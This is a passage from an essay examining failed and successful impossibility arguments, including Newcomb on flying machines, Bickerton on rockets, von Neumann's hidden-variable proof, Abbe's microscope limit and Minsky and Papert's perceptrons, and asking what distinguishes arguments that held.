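Even muscle can lift more than he thought. In 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled an aircraft called the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel. It weighed about 215 pounds with Allen on board. Its wings were almost thirty metres across, and it flew so slowly that a fit person could keep it up for nearly three hours. An animal with such wings could hardly fold them or walk, let alone survive a storm. Fifty pounds may be close to the limit for a modern flying bird, which also has to feed, breed and escape from predators, but a machine doesn't have to do those things.

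### Newcomb and the doubled machine

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous American astronomers of his time, made a more mathematical argument in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. He made it again in the weekly *Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew.

Newcomb's 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?* compares two flying machines of the same design, one twice as big as the other in every dimension. The larger one has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the volume, and so 8 times the weight, but its wings have only 2 × 2 = 4 times the area. Each square foot of wing must therefore carry twice as much. Newcomb inferred that the smallest machine had the best chance of flying, and that the first successful one would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

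In Newcomb's 1903 version, which the newspaper summary *The Prospects for Flying* retold at length, the first machine fits into a watch-case and can carry a button around the room. A machine twice the size could carry two or three buttons, but not more than four. Newcomb asked how many times the inventor could enlarge the machine before it fell to the ground, and whether any size would carry a person.

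The geometry is correct, but the conclusion about buttons holds only if both machines fly at the same speed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ C ρ v² S

where S is the area of the wing, v its speed through the air, ρ the density of the air, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and tilt. In level flight the lift equals the weight. When the weight grows 8 times and the area 4 times, v² has to double, so v grows by √2, or about 1.4. A machine twice the size can carry eight times the weight if it flies 1.4 times as fast.

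People had seen this in birds long before 1901. Mather's article gives measurements of wing area per pound of body weight for various animals. The table below adds two aircraft and lists the speed each flyer needs according to the equation, assuming they all have the same kind of wing and fly in the same air.

| Flyer | Wing area per pound (square feet) | Speed needed (sparrow = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
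| Gnat | 48.9 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow | 2.7 | 1 |
| Pigeon | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Vulture | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| Wright brothers' machine, 1903 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| Australian crane | 0.41 | 2.6 |
| Boeing 747, fully loaded | 0.006 | 20 |

Each square foot of a crane's wing carries more than a hundred times as much weight as a square foot of a gnat's, yet Mather reported that few birds fly higher or stay up longer than the crane. The Wrights gave their machine more wing area per pound than the crane has.

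A larger machine does need more power for its weight. The power needed is drag multiplied by speed, so if drag stays the same fraction of the weight, a machine of twice the size needs 8 × 1.41 = 11.3 times the power. Newcomb estimated that an engine of twice the size would have more than four times the horsepower but less than eight. So if an inventor keeps enlarging one design, it will eventually become too heavy for its engine. Whether this happens before it can carry a person depends on how much spare power the small machine had, and Newcomb gave no figure for that.

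Newcomb had also seen evidence that the limit was far away. Hiram Maxim had built a steam-powered machine weighing about three and a half tons, and when he ran it along a track in 1894, its wings lifted it off the rails. *Side-lights on Astronomy* (Newcomb, 1906), which combines Newcomb's two articles, mentions this experiment and explains that a wing at any small tilt can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. Newcomb therefore knew about the effect of speed, but he thought it created the problem of how to land.

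Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage from Newcomb's 1903 article in which he imagined the owner of an aeroplane flying at several hundred feet per second. If the owner slowed down, he would begin to fall, and tilting the wings further to keep up the lift would increase the resistance. Newcomb did not think that even the most imaginative inventor had put a solution on paper.

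But the extra resistance is useful to a pilot who wants to stop. Near the ground, the pilot raises the nose, which maintains lift while drag slows the plane, and the wheels touch down just as the wings stop carrying the weight. Otto Lilienthal had landed gliders in much the same way about two thousand times in Germany in the 1890s, controlling them by shifting his body. The speed Newcomb assumed was also too high. He had in mind a plane ten feet square, while the Wrights used five times that area and flew at about 45 feet per second. On their first flight, into a strong wind, they moved over the ground at only ten feet per second.

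Newcomb also argued that engine failure would be "necessarily fatal" in a flying machine, which would drop like a wounded bird, whereas a broken-down steamship floats. But Lilienthal's gliders flew without engines, and an aeroplane whose engine stops becomes a glider. This is dangerous in the wrong place but not necessarily fatal.

Alexander Graham Bell suggested that inventors could get around the scaling law if, instead of enlarging one machine, they changed the design so that it amounted to many small ones joined together. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true", and restricted his law to machines built on exactly the same model. He even said that ten thousand of the watchmaker's flyers might carry a man if anyone could work out how to combine them. The narrower law did little to limit inventors, who could change the design, but Newcomb didn't change his conclusion.

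In his 1901 article, he wrote that a flying machine might carry a man if someone discovered a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh 1.08 tonnes, close to his limit, but no metal that thin is stiff. The Wrights used a different design, which got its stiffness from the structure rather than the material. They covered two wings with cotton cloth, set one above the other, and joined them with wooden struts and diagonal steel wires, as in a bridge. The joined wings were stiff even though each was light and bent easily by itself.

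### Squaring the circle and flying

Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* includes another passage from the 1903 article, in which Newcomb compared flight with the old problems of geometry. Mathematicians had admitted that they could not square the circle, and he suggested that engineers might have to admit the same about flight. He added that past experience did not make this conclusion necessary.

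The comparison leaves out that the mathematicians gave up because they had a proof covering every construction with straight edge and compasses. For flight, Newcomb had a list of difficulties and a record of failures. He had described the difference himself in 1901, when he wrote that mathematicians reached the negative answer in geometry only after learning how to investigate whether a solution was possible.

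Newcomb had a second reason for pessimism. He wrote that, as an almost universal rule, people solve a problem that defeated their predecessors only by discovering some agency that the predecessors had no idea of. This is a reasonable rule, and the petrol engine could count as such an agency. But Newcomb considered steam and electricity for powering a flying machine, but not petrol, although petrol cars had been on the roads since the 1880s. His 1903 article responded to Langley's attempt the same month to launch a full-sized aircraft, which crashed into the Potomac. Langley's aircraft had a 52-horsepower petrol engine that weighed only about 200 pounds.

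His best-known verdict is in the 1906 book. It concerns "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force", and he held that no combination of them could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. He considered the demonstration of this to be "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact". To overcome the obstacle, he suggested, people might need a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity. By the time the book came out, the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing, though few people had seen them do it. (A blunter remark, that flight by heavier machines is "unpractical and insignificant", circulates widely under Newcomb's name, but Today in Science History knows of no original source for it.)

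Newcomb had limited his claim to what people already knew how to use, so a later discovery would not have refuted him. But he was wrong even within that limit. In 1911, two years after Newcomb died, Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York by way of Chicago. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) pointed out that Atwood's machine of metal, wood and canvas had involved no new force or material.

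Newcomb also applied the same geometry to airships, where it gave a useful result. An airship floats, so its lift grows with its volume. Doubling its dimensions multiplies its lift by eight but its air resistance at a given speed by only four. Newcomb therefore recommended building airships at least 200 feet in diameter and four or five times as long. The German airship *Hindenburg*, which carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, was 804 feet long, though narrower than he had proposed.

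Newcomb also had a good answer to people who said that after so many wonders nothing was impossible. He argued that this does not follow for a wonder people have long sought and never found. No one in 1800 would have predicted the railway, the telegraph or the telephone, but everyone would have predicted the flying machine, which had not arrived. Scientists who called something absurd were sometimes right. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and people ridiculed the scientists who objected. Newcomb thought the plan made no more sense than blowing up the water in New York Harbor to raise the tide for a large ship, and the aeroplane's success does not make either plan more plausible.

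### Bickerton and the energy to leave the Earth

The first widely known argument against space rockets was a much simpler mistake. In 1919 the physicist Robert Goddard published a study of how rockets could reach great heights. Carter's *Rockets to the Moon* describes a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that replied to Goddard. It claimed that a rocket cannot work in a vacuum because it has nothing to push against, and that Goddard lacked the knowledge taught daily in high schools.

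A rocket needs something to push on, as the editorial writer said, and it pushes on its own exhaust. Expelling the gas backward drives the rocket forward, with or without air. Goddard fired a revolver in a vacuum and showed that it still recoiled. Air gets in the way of the exhaust, so the main engines of the Saturn V Moon rocket gave about 15% more thrust in a vacuum than at the ground. The *Times* published a correction in July 1969, while three astronauts were on their way to the Moon.

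In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a retired professor of chemistry, calculated that sending a projectile away from the Earth was "basically impossible". To escape, the projectile needs a speed of seven miles a second, or about 11.3 kilometres a second. A gram moving that fast has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive Bickerton could name, contains less than 1,500 calories per gram, so even with nothing to carry it has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces the passage as the writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted it in *Profiles of the Future*.

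Both of Bickerton's numbers are right. Clarke's first correction was that a rocket needs energy more than violence. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases about 2,300 calories per gram, much more than nitroglycerine but still far below the 15,180 needed to escape the Earth. His second correction, which removes the objection entirely, was that the fuel does not have to escape. It can burn near the Earth and stay behind, as long as it passes its energy to the payload. Clarke calculated that Bickerton's figures therefore require at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine for each pound of payload.

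The real requirement is higher than ten, because a rocket can't burn all its fuel at the start. Fuel that burns late must first be lifted and accelerated by fuel that burned earlier. To find the true figure, suppose that a rocket of mass m throws a small mass of gas backwards at speed u. The gas and the rocket gain equal and opposite momentum, so

m dv = −u dm

where dv is the gain in the rocket's speed and dm is the change in its mass, which is negative. Adding up all the small gains from launch until the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903:

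final speed = u × ln(mass at launch / mass at the end)

An engine that turned all the energy of its fuel into motion of the exhaust would satisfy ½u² = energy per kilogram. Bickerton's 1,500 calories per gram is 6.28 million joules per kilogram, which gives u ≈ 3.5 kilometres per second. The rocket has to go 3.2 times as fast as its own exhaust. This is possible, because each new puff of gas adds to the speed that the rocket already has. The ratio of the masses must be

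e^(11.3 / 3.54) ≈ 24

so each kilogram that escapes needs 23 kilograms of nitroglycerine. The payload ends up with about 44% of the energy, and the exhaust carries off the rest.

Real engines are imperfect, and fuel tanks add weight. Suppose that tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the fuel. Of every 24 tonnes at launch, 23 would be fuel. The tanks and engines would weigh 2.3 tonnes, but only one tonne would be left for them and the payload, so a single rocket of this kind could not escape the Earth. But rocket designers can stack several rockets and drop each one when it is empty. With three stages that each provide a third of the speed, the same assumptions give a launch mass of 45 tonnes for each tonne of payload.

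Bickerton's shortfall of ten to one therefore meant that spaceflight would need a lot of fuel, but did not rule it out. In 1959, thirty-three years after his paper, the Soviet probe Lunik II hit the Moon. Clarke put its payload at half a ton and its fuel at several hundred tons, most of which burned within a few miles of the ground. Some of the extra fuel was needed to overcome air resistance and to hold the rocket up against gravity while it gained speed.

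Bickerton would have been right about a lump of explosive that had to carry itself away from the Earth. He was writing about "shooting at the moon", and the bridging premise may have come from imagining something like a shell. Another popular objection relied on the same picture. Carter reports that T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the science-fiction magazine *Amazing Stories* in the early 1930s, did not believe in space travel because the acceleration would crush the pilot. In Jules Verne's novel about a trip to the Moon, the travellers are fired into space from a gun 900 feet long. Reaching escape speed over that distance would take more than 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity. A rocket can accelerate for much longer, and at three times the acceleration of gravity it reaches escape speed in a little over six minutes. It was reasonable to doubt that people could work under such forces,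 and Carter notes that the question was settled only by tests with pilots and centrifuges in the late 1950s.

In 1938, after Orson Welles's radio play about invaders from Mars frightened Americans, the news agency Science Service tried to calm them. According to Carter, it told them that a rocket could not, even theoretically, carry enough fuel to escape from Mars. The rocket equation, which had been in print for more than thirty years, contradicts this. Escaping from Mars takes a speed of about 5 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, which later kerosene engines reached, a rocket would need to weigh only 5.3 times as much with fuel as without it, so fuel would make up about 81% of its mass. The first stage of the Saturn V was about 94% fuel.

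### An analogy with flight

By the 1930s, supporters of space travel had begun to argue that experts, who had wrongly called the aeroplane impossible, might be wrong about the rocket too. P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society, made this argument in *Rockets Through Space*. A reviewer in *Nature* rejected it on 14 March 1936. He wrote that the difficulties of space travel were "of so fundamental a nature" that he had to dismiss the idea as essentially impracticable, and he believed the analogy with flight was misleading.

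The reviewer was right to distrust the analogy, since someone with a design for a perpetual-motion machine could use it just as well. Newcomb had made nearly the same point about the wonders of the nineteenth century. But rejecting the analogy did not show that space travel was impossible. To show that the difficulties were fundamental, a critic needed a limit that applied to rockets that drop their empty stages. The rocket equation sets no such limit, though the fuel required rises steeply with speed. In 1924, *Nature*'s reviewer of a book by the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth had been more careful and declined to say that Oberth's plan would never come about.

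The 1936 reviewer was the astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley. When he arrived in England in 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, reporters asked him about space travel, and he called it "utter bilge". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik the next year. Part of Woolley's objection in 1956 was that nobody would put up enough money, which was a more reasonable claim than the one in his review.

In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a particular city was impossible "for many years". He was confident that nobody in the world knew how to build one. The Soviet Union first flew a missile that far in August 1957, almost twelve years later. Bush was right about the next few years but wrong to advise Americans to leave such weapons out of their thinking.

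Clarke, who had been promoting space travel since the 1930s, admitted that he and his fellow enthusiasts had also misjudged it, expecting it to take longer and cost much less than it did. He wrote that they would have been completely discouraged if they had known in the 1930s that it would cost billions of dollars.

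## Correct theorems that did not rule out what they seemed to

Newcomb and Bickerton calculated correctly, but neither had a theorem about flying machines or rockets. Scientists have also drawn false conclusions from proven theorems, and one such mistake lasted more than a century.

### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller particles, usually predicts only probabilities. Physicists can prepare two electrons in exactly the same way, make the same measurement on both and get different results. Perhaps the electrons differed in some respect that the theory leaves out, which physicists call a hidden variable. This idea had a good precedent, since the pressure of a gas is an average over the movements of molecules that nobody tracks.

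In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to exclude hidden variables. He considered a large collection of particles that all have the same quantum state. If hidden variables exist, we could in principle sort the collection into groups whose particles also have the same hidden-variable values. Within a group, measuring any one quantity would give the same result for every particle. Von Neumann proved from four assumptions that no such groups exist.

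Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, go through the four. One is that every physical quantity has an average in every group. Two others match quantities with mathematical objects called operators, so that a sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators. The remaining assumption is a rule about averages:

average of (R + S) = average of R + average of S

This is obvious if we can measure R and S on the same particle and add the results. But in quantum mechanics, measuring one quantity often rules out measuring another at the same time, in which case finding R + S takes a separate experiment.

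Bell's example was the spin of an electron, which in suitable units is +1 or −1 along any direction we measure. Let R be the spin towards the east and S the spin towards the north. R + S is √2 times the spin towards the north-east, so measuring it gives +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fix all three results for an electron, the rule requires two numbers that are each +1 or −1 to add up to √2 or −√2. They can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so the rule excludes hidden variables.

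But a single electron's values need not add up. Suppose physicists prepare many electrons with spins pointing north-east, so that R + S is always √2, or 1.414. Quantum mechanics predicts that R will be +1 for about 85% of them and −1 for the rest, an average of 0.707, and the same goes for S. Now imagine that each electron carries hidden values for R, S and R + S, in these proportions. The rule then holds for the collection's averages, since 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414, even though it fails for every individual electron. Experiments have only ever tested the rule on collections.

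Grete Hermann, a German philosopher trained as a mathematician, made this objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with the rule about averages. Quantum mechanics implies the rule for particles that share a quantum state. But to extend it to a group selected by a new feature, von Neumann had to assume that new features make no difference, which was what he wanted to prove. The physicist John Bell independently made the same objection in 1966, 34 years after the proof appeared.

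Von Neumann's theorem had seemed to rule out hidden-variable theories, but in 1952 David Bohm published one that gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics. It revived an idea that Louis de Broglie had put forward in the 1920s. Bohm's particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their movement. But the result of a momentum measurement depends partly on the apparatus, so it does not reveal a momentum the particle already had. A particle shut in a box can be at rest, yet anyone who opens the box and measures its momentum will find it moving. Einstein disliked this strange result, but it is consistent. De Broglie admitted that he had overestimated how much von Neumann's theorem covered.

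Many physicists had overestimated von Neumann's proof. Dardashti cites two who wrote in 1963 that the question of hidden variables had received a "rather decisive answer". Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that the mistake was theirs and not von Neumann's. Von Neumann wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that causality was finished, and that quantum mechanics might be false. On Dieks's reading, he claimed only that hidden variables cannot have the mathematical structure that quantum mechanics gives to physical quantities, and the hidden variables in Bohm's theory do not have it. Dieks also thinks that Hermann and Bell misunderstood the rule about averages. On his account, it is unclear what R + S means if nobody can measure R and S together, and von Neumann used the rule to define it, so the rule cannot be a false assumption.

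Mermin and Schack answer that von Neumann didn't need this definition, because his assumptions about operators already settle what R + S is. The rule is then a substantive claim that can fail for the hidden groups without changing any prediction. They also point to his conclusion that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a description other than the statistical one to be possible.

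Mermin and Schack's argument seems stronger. Von Neumann's caveats allowed that quantum mechanics might be wrong, but he did not consider that hidden variables might exist even if all its predictions were right, as in Bohm's theory. Dieks can take "false" to refer only to the mathematical structure, but that makes the claim much weaker than it sounds.

*Grete Hermann* (2008) gives the usual account, in which physicists ignored Hermann's refutation for nearly thirty years. Dieks adds some less dramatic reasons for the neglect. Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read an early version in 1933, and Weizsäcker conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables. But Hermann published the objection in an obscure philosophical series and left it out of her short summary for scientists. She had also decided that nobody needed to look for hidden variables,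 so her readers had little reason to care about a gap in the proof.

Bell then proved a better theorem, which applied the rule only to quantities that can be measured together and still excluded hidden variables for all but the simplest systems. He pointed out that his own proof assumed that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else is measured at the same time. This assumption fails in any hidden-variable theory that agrees with quantum mechanics, including Bohm's.

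### The diffraction limit

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the finest detail that a microscope can show. He considered a specimen with parallel lines a distance d apart. Some of the light goes straight through, and some spreads out into side beams, an effect called diffraction. The closer the lines, the wider the angle of the side beams. The direct beam alone contains no information about the spacing, so the lens must also catch at least one side beam. It can do this for the finest lines when the light arrives at a slant, so that the direct beam enters at one edge of the lens and the side beam at the opposite edge. The smallest spacing is then

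d = λ / (2n sin α) = λ / (2NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light, n is the refractive index of the material between the specimen and the lens, and α is the widest angle from the axis at which the lens collects light. NA, the numerical aperture, is short for n sin α. A good lens in oil might have n = 1.5 and α = 56°, which gives an NA of about 1.25. With green light of 500 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre),

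d = 500 / (2 × 1.25) = 200 nanometres

Lens makers could not do much better, because sin α is never more than 1. Even a perfect lens in the same oil could not resolve details smaller than 167 nanometres.

A typical bacterium is about 1,000 nanometres long, so its interior is mostly a blur under a conventional light microscope. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) suggests that this may be why biologists used to think bacteria had little internal structure. Electron microscopes show much finer detail because electrons have a far shorter wavelength, but they are very difficult to use on living cells. In a talk at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the physicist Stefan Hell said that Abbe's formula is carved on a memorial in Jena, and that scientists still took it as the practical limit when he was a student in the late 1980s.

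Abbe had written that *no* microscope could separate parts that were too close for the lens to catch the side beam. This is true when a microscope forms its image from all the parts at once, because each point of the specimen becomes a spot about 200 nanometres wide and the spots of close neighbours merge. But biologists often label the parts of a cell with fluorescent molecules, and they can switch these molecules on and off so that neighbours shine at different times and their spots do not merge.

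Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way to do this in 1994. One laser beam makes the molecules in a spot about 200 nanometres wide fluoresce. A second beam, in the shape of a ring, switches off the molecules that it hits before they can fluoresce. Diffraction blurs the ring too, but there is no light at its exact centre. As the operator turns up the power, the ring switches off molecules closer and closer to the centre, and the part that still shines has a width of

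d = λ / (2NA √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the peak intensity of the ring and Iₛ is a constant that depends on the molecule. If I is 99 times Iₛ, the width falls from 200 nanometres to 20. The microscope moves the spot across the specimen and records how much light comes back from each position. The lens still blurs this light, but the blur doesn't matter, because the operator knows which tiny region the light came from. Hell's group got the method to work in 2000.

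Another method locates molecules individually. Eric Betzig proposed it in 1995 and, according to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*, first used it in 2006. Only a few scattered molecules shine at a time, so each makes a separate blurred spot. A computer estimates the centre of the spot, with an error that shrinks as the detector collects more particles of light, or photons:

error ≈ 200 nanometres / √(number of photons)

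With 100 photons the error is 20 nanometres, and with 10,000 it is 2. The operator then switches on a few other molecules and repeats the process until the positions form a complete picture.

Neither method breaks the laws of optics, and Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* notes that Abbe's limit still holds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that patterned illumination can at most double the resolution as long as fluorescence is proportional to the light that causes it. Hell's ring gets past that limit because the proportionality fails. A molecule that is already off cannot get any darker, so extra power only affects molecules nearer the centre.

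No one proposed Hell's method for 121 years, but some physicists had doubted the limit earlier. Slides from the University of Wuppertal quote Giuliano Toraldo di Francia, who argued in 1955 that better detectors might one day distinguish the image of two points from the image of one, however close the points were. He concluded that the known limit on separating two points was at most practical.

### Perceptrons

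In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began to build and simulate learning machines called perceptrons. A perceptron runs many simple tests on a picture, multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. By the 1960s perhaps a hundred groups were experimenting with these machines, according to Minsky and Papert, whose book *Perceptrons* (1969) examined what they could and could not do.

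The best-known limit concerns a function called exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that a single unit could compute it from the inputs x₁ and x₂, by outputting 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than the threshold θ. The four possible inputs would require the following:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
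4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding lines 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts line 4, so no choice of weights works.

Two units that feed into a third can do it. Unit A detects whether at least one input is 1, and unit B detects whether both are.

| x₁ | x₂ | A: is x₁ + x₂ > 0.5? | B: is x₁ + x₂ > 1.5? | Output: is A − B > 0.5? |
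| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert used the same kind of argument for a harder task, deciding whether all the parts of a drawing are connected. They assumed that each test uses only the points in a small region. Their example is a long drawing in two pieces that becomes connected if we change its left end or its right end, but not both. No test covers both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the total whether or not we make the other. If each change alone lifts the total above the threshold, both together lift it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the drawing with both changes as connected. Letting the tests use points anywhere in the picture does not help much, because on a grid of 100 by 100 points each test may still need many hundreds of them.

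These theorems are correct, but they don't cover networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert knew that such networks could compute more. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown how to build logical functions out of threshold units. But nobody had a good way to train the extra layers. If the output is wrong, Rosenblatt's method can correct the weights of the last unit, but it provides no way to tell which earlier units to change. Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert gave their intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile, and said that it was important for someone to confirm or reject it.

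The guess was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called backpropagation, which others had found earlier. They replaced the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve, which let them use calculus to work out how a small change to any weight, in any layer, would affect the error. Their networks learned exclusive-or, among other tasks. Developers still use backpropagation to train language models. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network with the same two-layer arrangement as the one in the table.

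Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning depended on the tests being fixed before training starts, often at random. They saw "little chance of much good coming" from giving such a machine a hard problem unless someone had chosen its tests with the task in mind. This was reasonable for Rosenblatt's machines. With backpropagation, however, the early layers serve as the tests, and training adjusts them to suit the task.

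Funding for neural networks fell sharply after 1969. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, claims that the book nearly killed the field, but also says the decline had several causes. One was probably that the machines had already disappointed people. According to Minsky and Papert, the machines usually worked well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks became harder.

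### Theorems as lists of assumptions

Dardashti argues that physicists should at first treat no-go theorems as "go theorems". Those who still want to reach the goal can read the theorem as a list of assumptions, at least one of which they must give up, and try replacing them one at a time. If every replacement leads to a new contradiction or an absurd consequence, the case that the goal is impossible gets stronger. Dardashti thinks that before they have tried this, the theorem is an unreliable reason to stop.

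A theorem's stated assumptions may leave out the one that matters, as happened with a 1967 theorem about symmetries. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the symmetries of space and time could not be combined with the internal symmetries of particles, such as the one that relates protons to neutrons. They called one condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that better analysts would remove it. But the assumption that failed was one they had not listed, that the symmetries must be represented by a type of algebra called a Lie algebra. Mathematicians had introduced a more general type of algebra in the mid-1950s, and three groups used it without realising it when they combined the symmetries between 1971 and 1974. None of the groups was trying to get round the theorem, and none mentioned the theorem in their first papers.

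Dardashti's other examples include a theorem that Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981, which seemed to rule out simulating particles such as neutrinos on a grid of points. In 1992 David Kaplan found a way to do it by giving the grid an extra dimension. These cases show that physicists can get round a correct theorem, but not how often they do, since Dardashti chose theorems that people did get round.

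People can also apply a theorem to the wrong goal. In 1964 Bell proved, under some natural assumptions, that no theory in which influences travel at most at the speed of light can reproduce all the quantum predictions for pairs of distant particles. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, points out that theorems like this do not rule out building a non-quantum machine that reproduces the same statistics. A computer can simulate both particles and pass information between the simulations.

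Anyone can ask what a theorem about AI assumes, whether it concerns what a transformer can compute or, like the Ingenia theorem, whether a machine can learn to behave like a person. String theorists already read their own no-go theorems this way. They want to know whether their theory allows a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, as ours seems to, and several theorems rule this out under certain conditions. *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) treats these theorems as a guide to what a solution must contain. The best known of them, by Juan Maldacena and Carlos Nuñez, does not apply if the solution includes objects called orientifolds, so the theorists include them.

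## What separates the two groups, and how much credence each kind earns

The arguments against perpetual motion and against a general test for halting have survived every attack so far. Five others failed: Le Conte's and Newcomb's arguments against flight, Bickerton's argument against leaving the Earth, the usual reading of von Neumann's proof, and Abbe's claim about the finest detail a microscope could show. The table compares all seven on features that might explain the difference. For the five that failed, it describes the situation shortly before someone did what the argument had ruled out. A "yes" counts in an argument's favour.

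| Feature | Perpetual motion | Halting tester | Le Conte | Newcomb | Bickerton | Von Neumann | Abbe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Held | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Limiting principle confirmed apart from the dispute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principle covers every design | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bridging premise tested | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | In part |
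| Large margin | Exact limit | Exact limit | 6 times | No figure | 10 times | Exact limit | Exact limit |
| Exact target | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nothing that exists breaks the supposed limit | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Argument had survived determined attacks | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Mostly |

(An exact limit forbids any excess at all, so the size of the margin makes no difference.)

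### Which features mattered

Four of the five failed arguments rested on a correct principle, so having one hardly distinguishes the two groups. Newcomb's geometry and Bickerton's energy figures are right, and physicists still use quantum mechanics and Abbe's formula. Only Le Conte's fifty-pound limit for flying animals was doubtful.

The two groups differ most clearly in scope and in the bridging premise. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, and Turing's proof applies to every program. Newcomb's rule applies only to enlarged copies of one machine, and Bickerton's calculation only to an explosive that has to carry itself the whole way. Yet Newcomb drew a conclusion about every flying machine, and Bickerton about every rocket, without testing whether all of them fit those descriptions.

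Le Conte's lightest possible machine weighed six times his limit, and Bickerton's projectile needed ten times the energy in its explosive. Margins that large protect a conclusion against measurement errors, but they don't help if the limit doesn't apply to the thing in question.

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, made a related mistake in May 1945. In the extracts from *Profiles of the Future* that Arsov reprints, Clarke says Cherwell correctly calculated that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel, and let the House of Lords conclude that it was impracticable. The figure meant only that the rocket would be big. Clarke estimated that a rocket carrying an early atomic bomb between continents had to weigh about 200 tons, and Soviet engineers built one of that kind.

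When an argument's target is vague, the person making the argument can move it later. Newcomb denied that anyone could build a "practicable" machine for flying "long distances". According to Clarke, when Newcomb heard about the Wrights, he replied that such machines could not carry a passenger as well as a pilot. The Wrights flew with a passenger in May 1908.

Vagueness about what a machine would be unable to do can also make a modest theorem seem to rule out general machine intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds, who used the no-free-lunch theorems to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. Those theorems still allow a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever face. *Impossibility Results in AI* covers dozens of theorems and concludes that some are too specific, or depend too much on unstated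 assumptions, to apply widely. It lists one proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding only under "degenerate conditions".

The cheapest check is whether an argument proves too much, because it can expose an error without locating it. Anyone in 1888 could have pointed Le Conte to a locomotive. Anyone who had read Mather's 1885 article could have pointed Newcomb to the crane, which carries far more weight on each square foot of wing than a gnat does. But the check finds nothing wrong with Bickerton's argument, since nobody in 1926 knew of anything that had left the Earth. (The table has "unclear" for von Neumann because de Broglie had already sketched a hidden-variable theory, but had given it up long before Bohm showed that it worked.)

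Critics found most of these faults early. Three years before Le Conte wrote, Mather had explained why evolution's failures didn't limit engineers. Bell told Newcomb how to get around the scaling law, and Newcomb agreed. The rocket equation had been in print for 23 years when Bickerton made his calculation. Hermann answered von Neumann within three years.

Abbe's argument is the hard case, because in 1873 every microscope formed its image from all parts of the specimen at once, as he assumed. A careful reader in 1900 could have noticed that his proof covered lenses but not every possible use of light, though they could not have said what the alternative was. That reader should have been nearly certain that better lenses would not overcome the limit, but much less certain that no other method could.

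Hindsight helps in all of these judgements. Armstrong and colleagues recommend assessing an old prediction only by what people knew when it was made, which is hard. Seven cases are also very few. A row of the table filled in by coin flips would sort all seven correctly one time in 128, so seven such rows would have about a one in 18 chance of including at least one perfect match. We have better evidence for scope and the bridging premise because we know how each argument failed, and it went wrong in those places.

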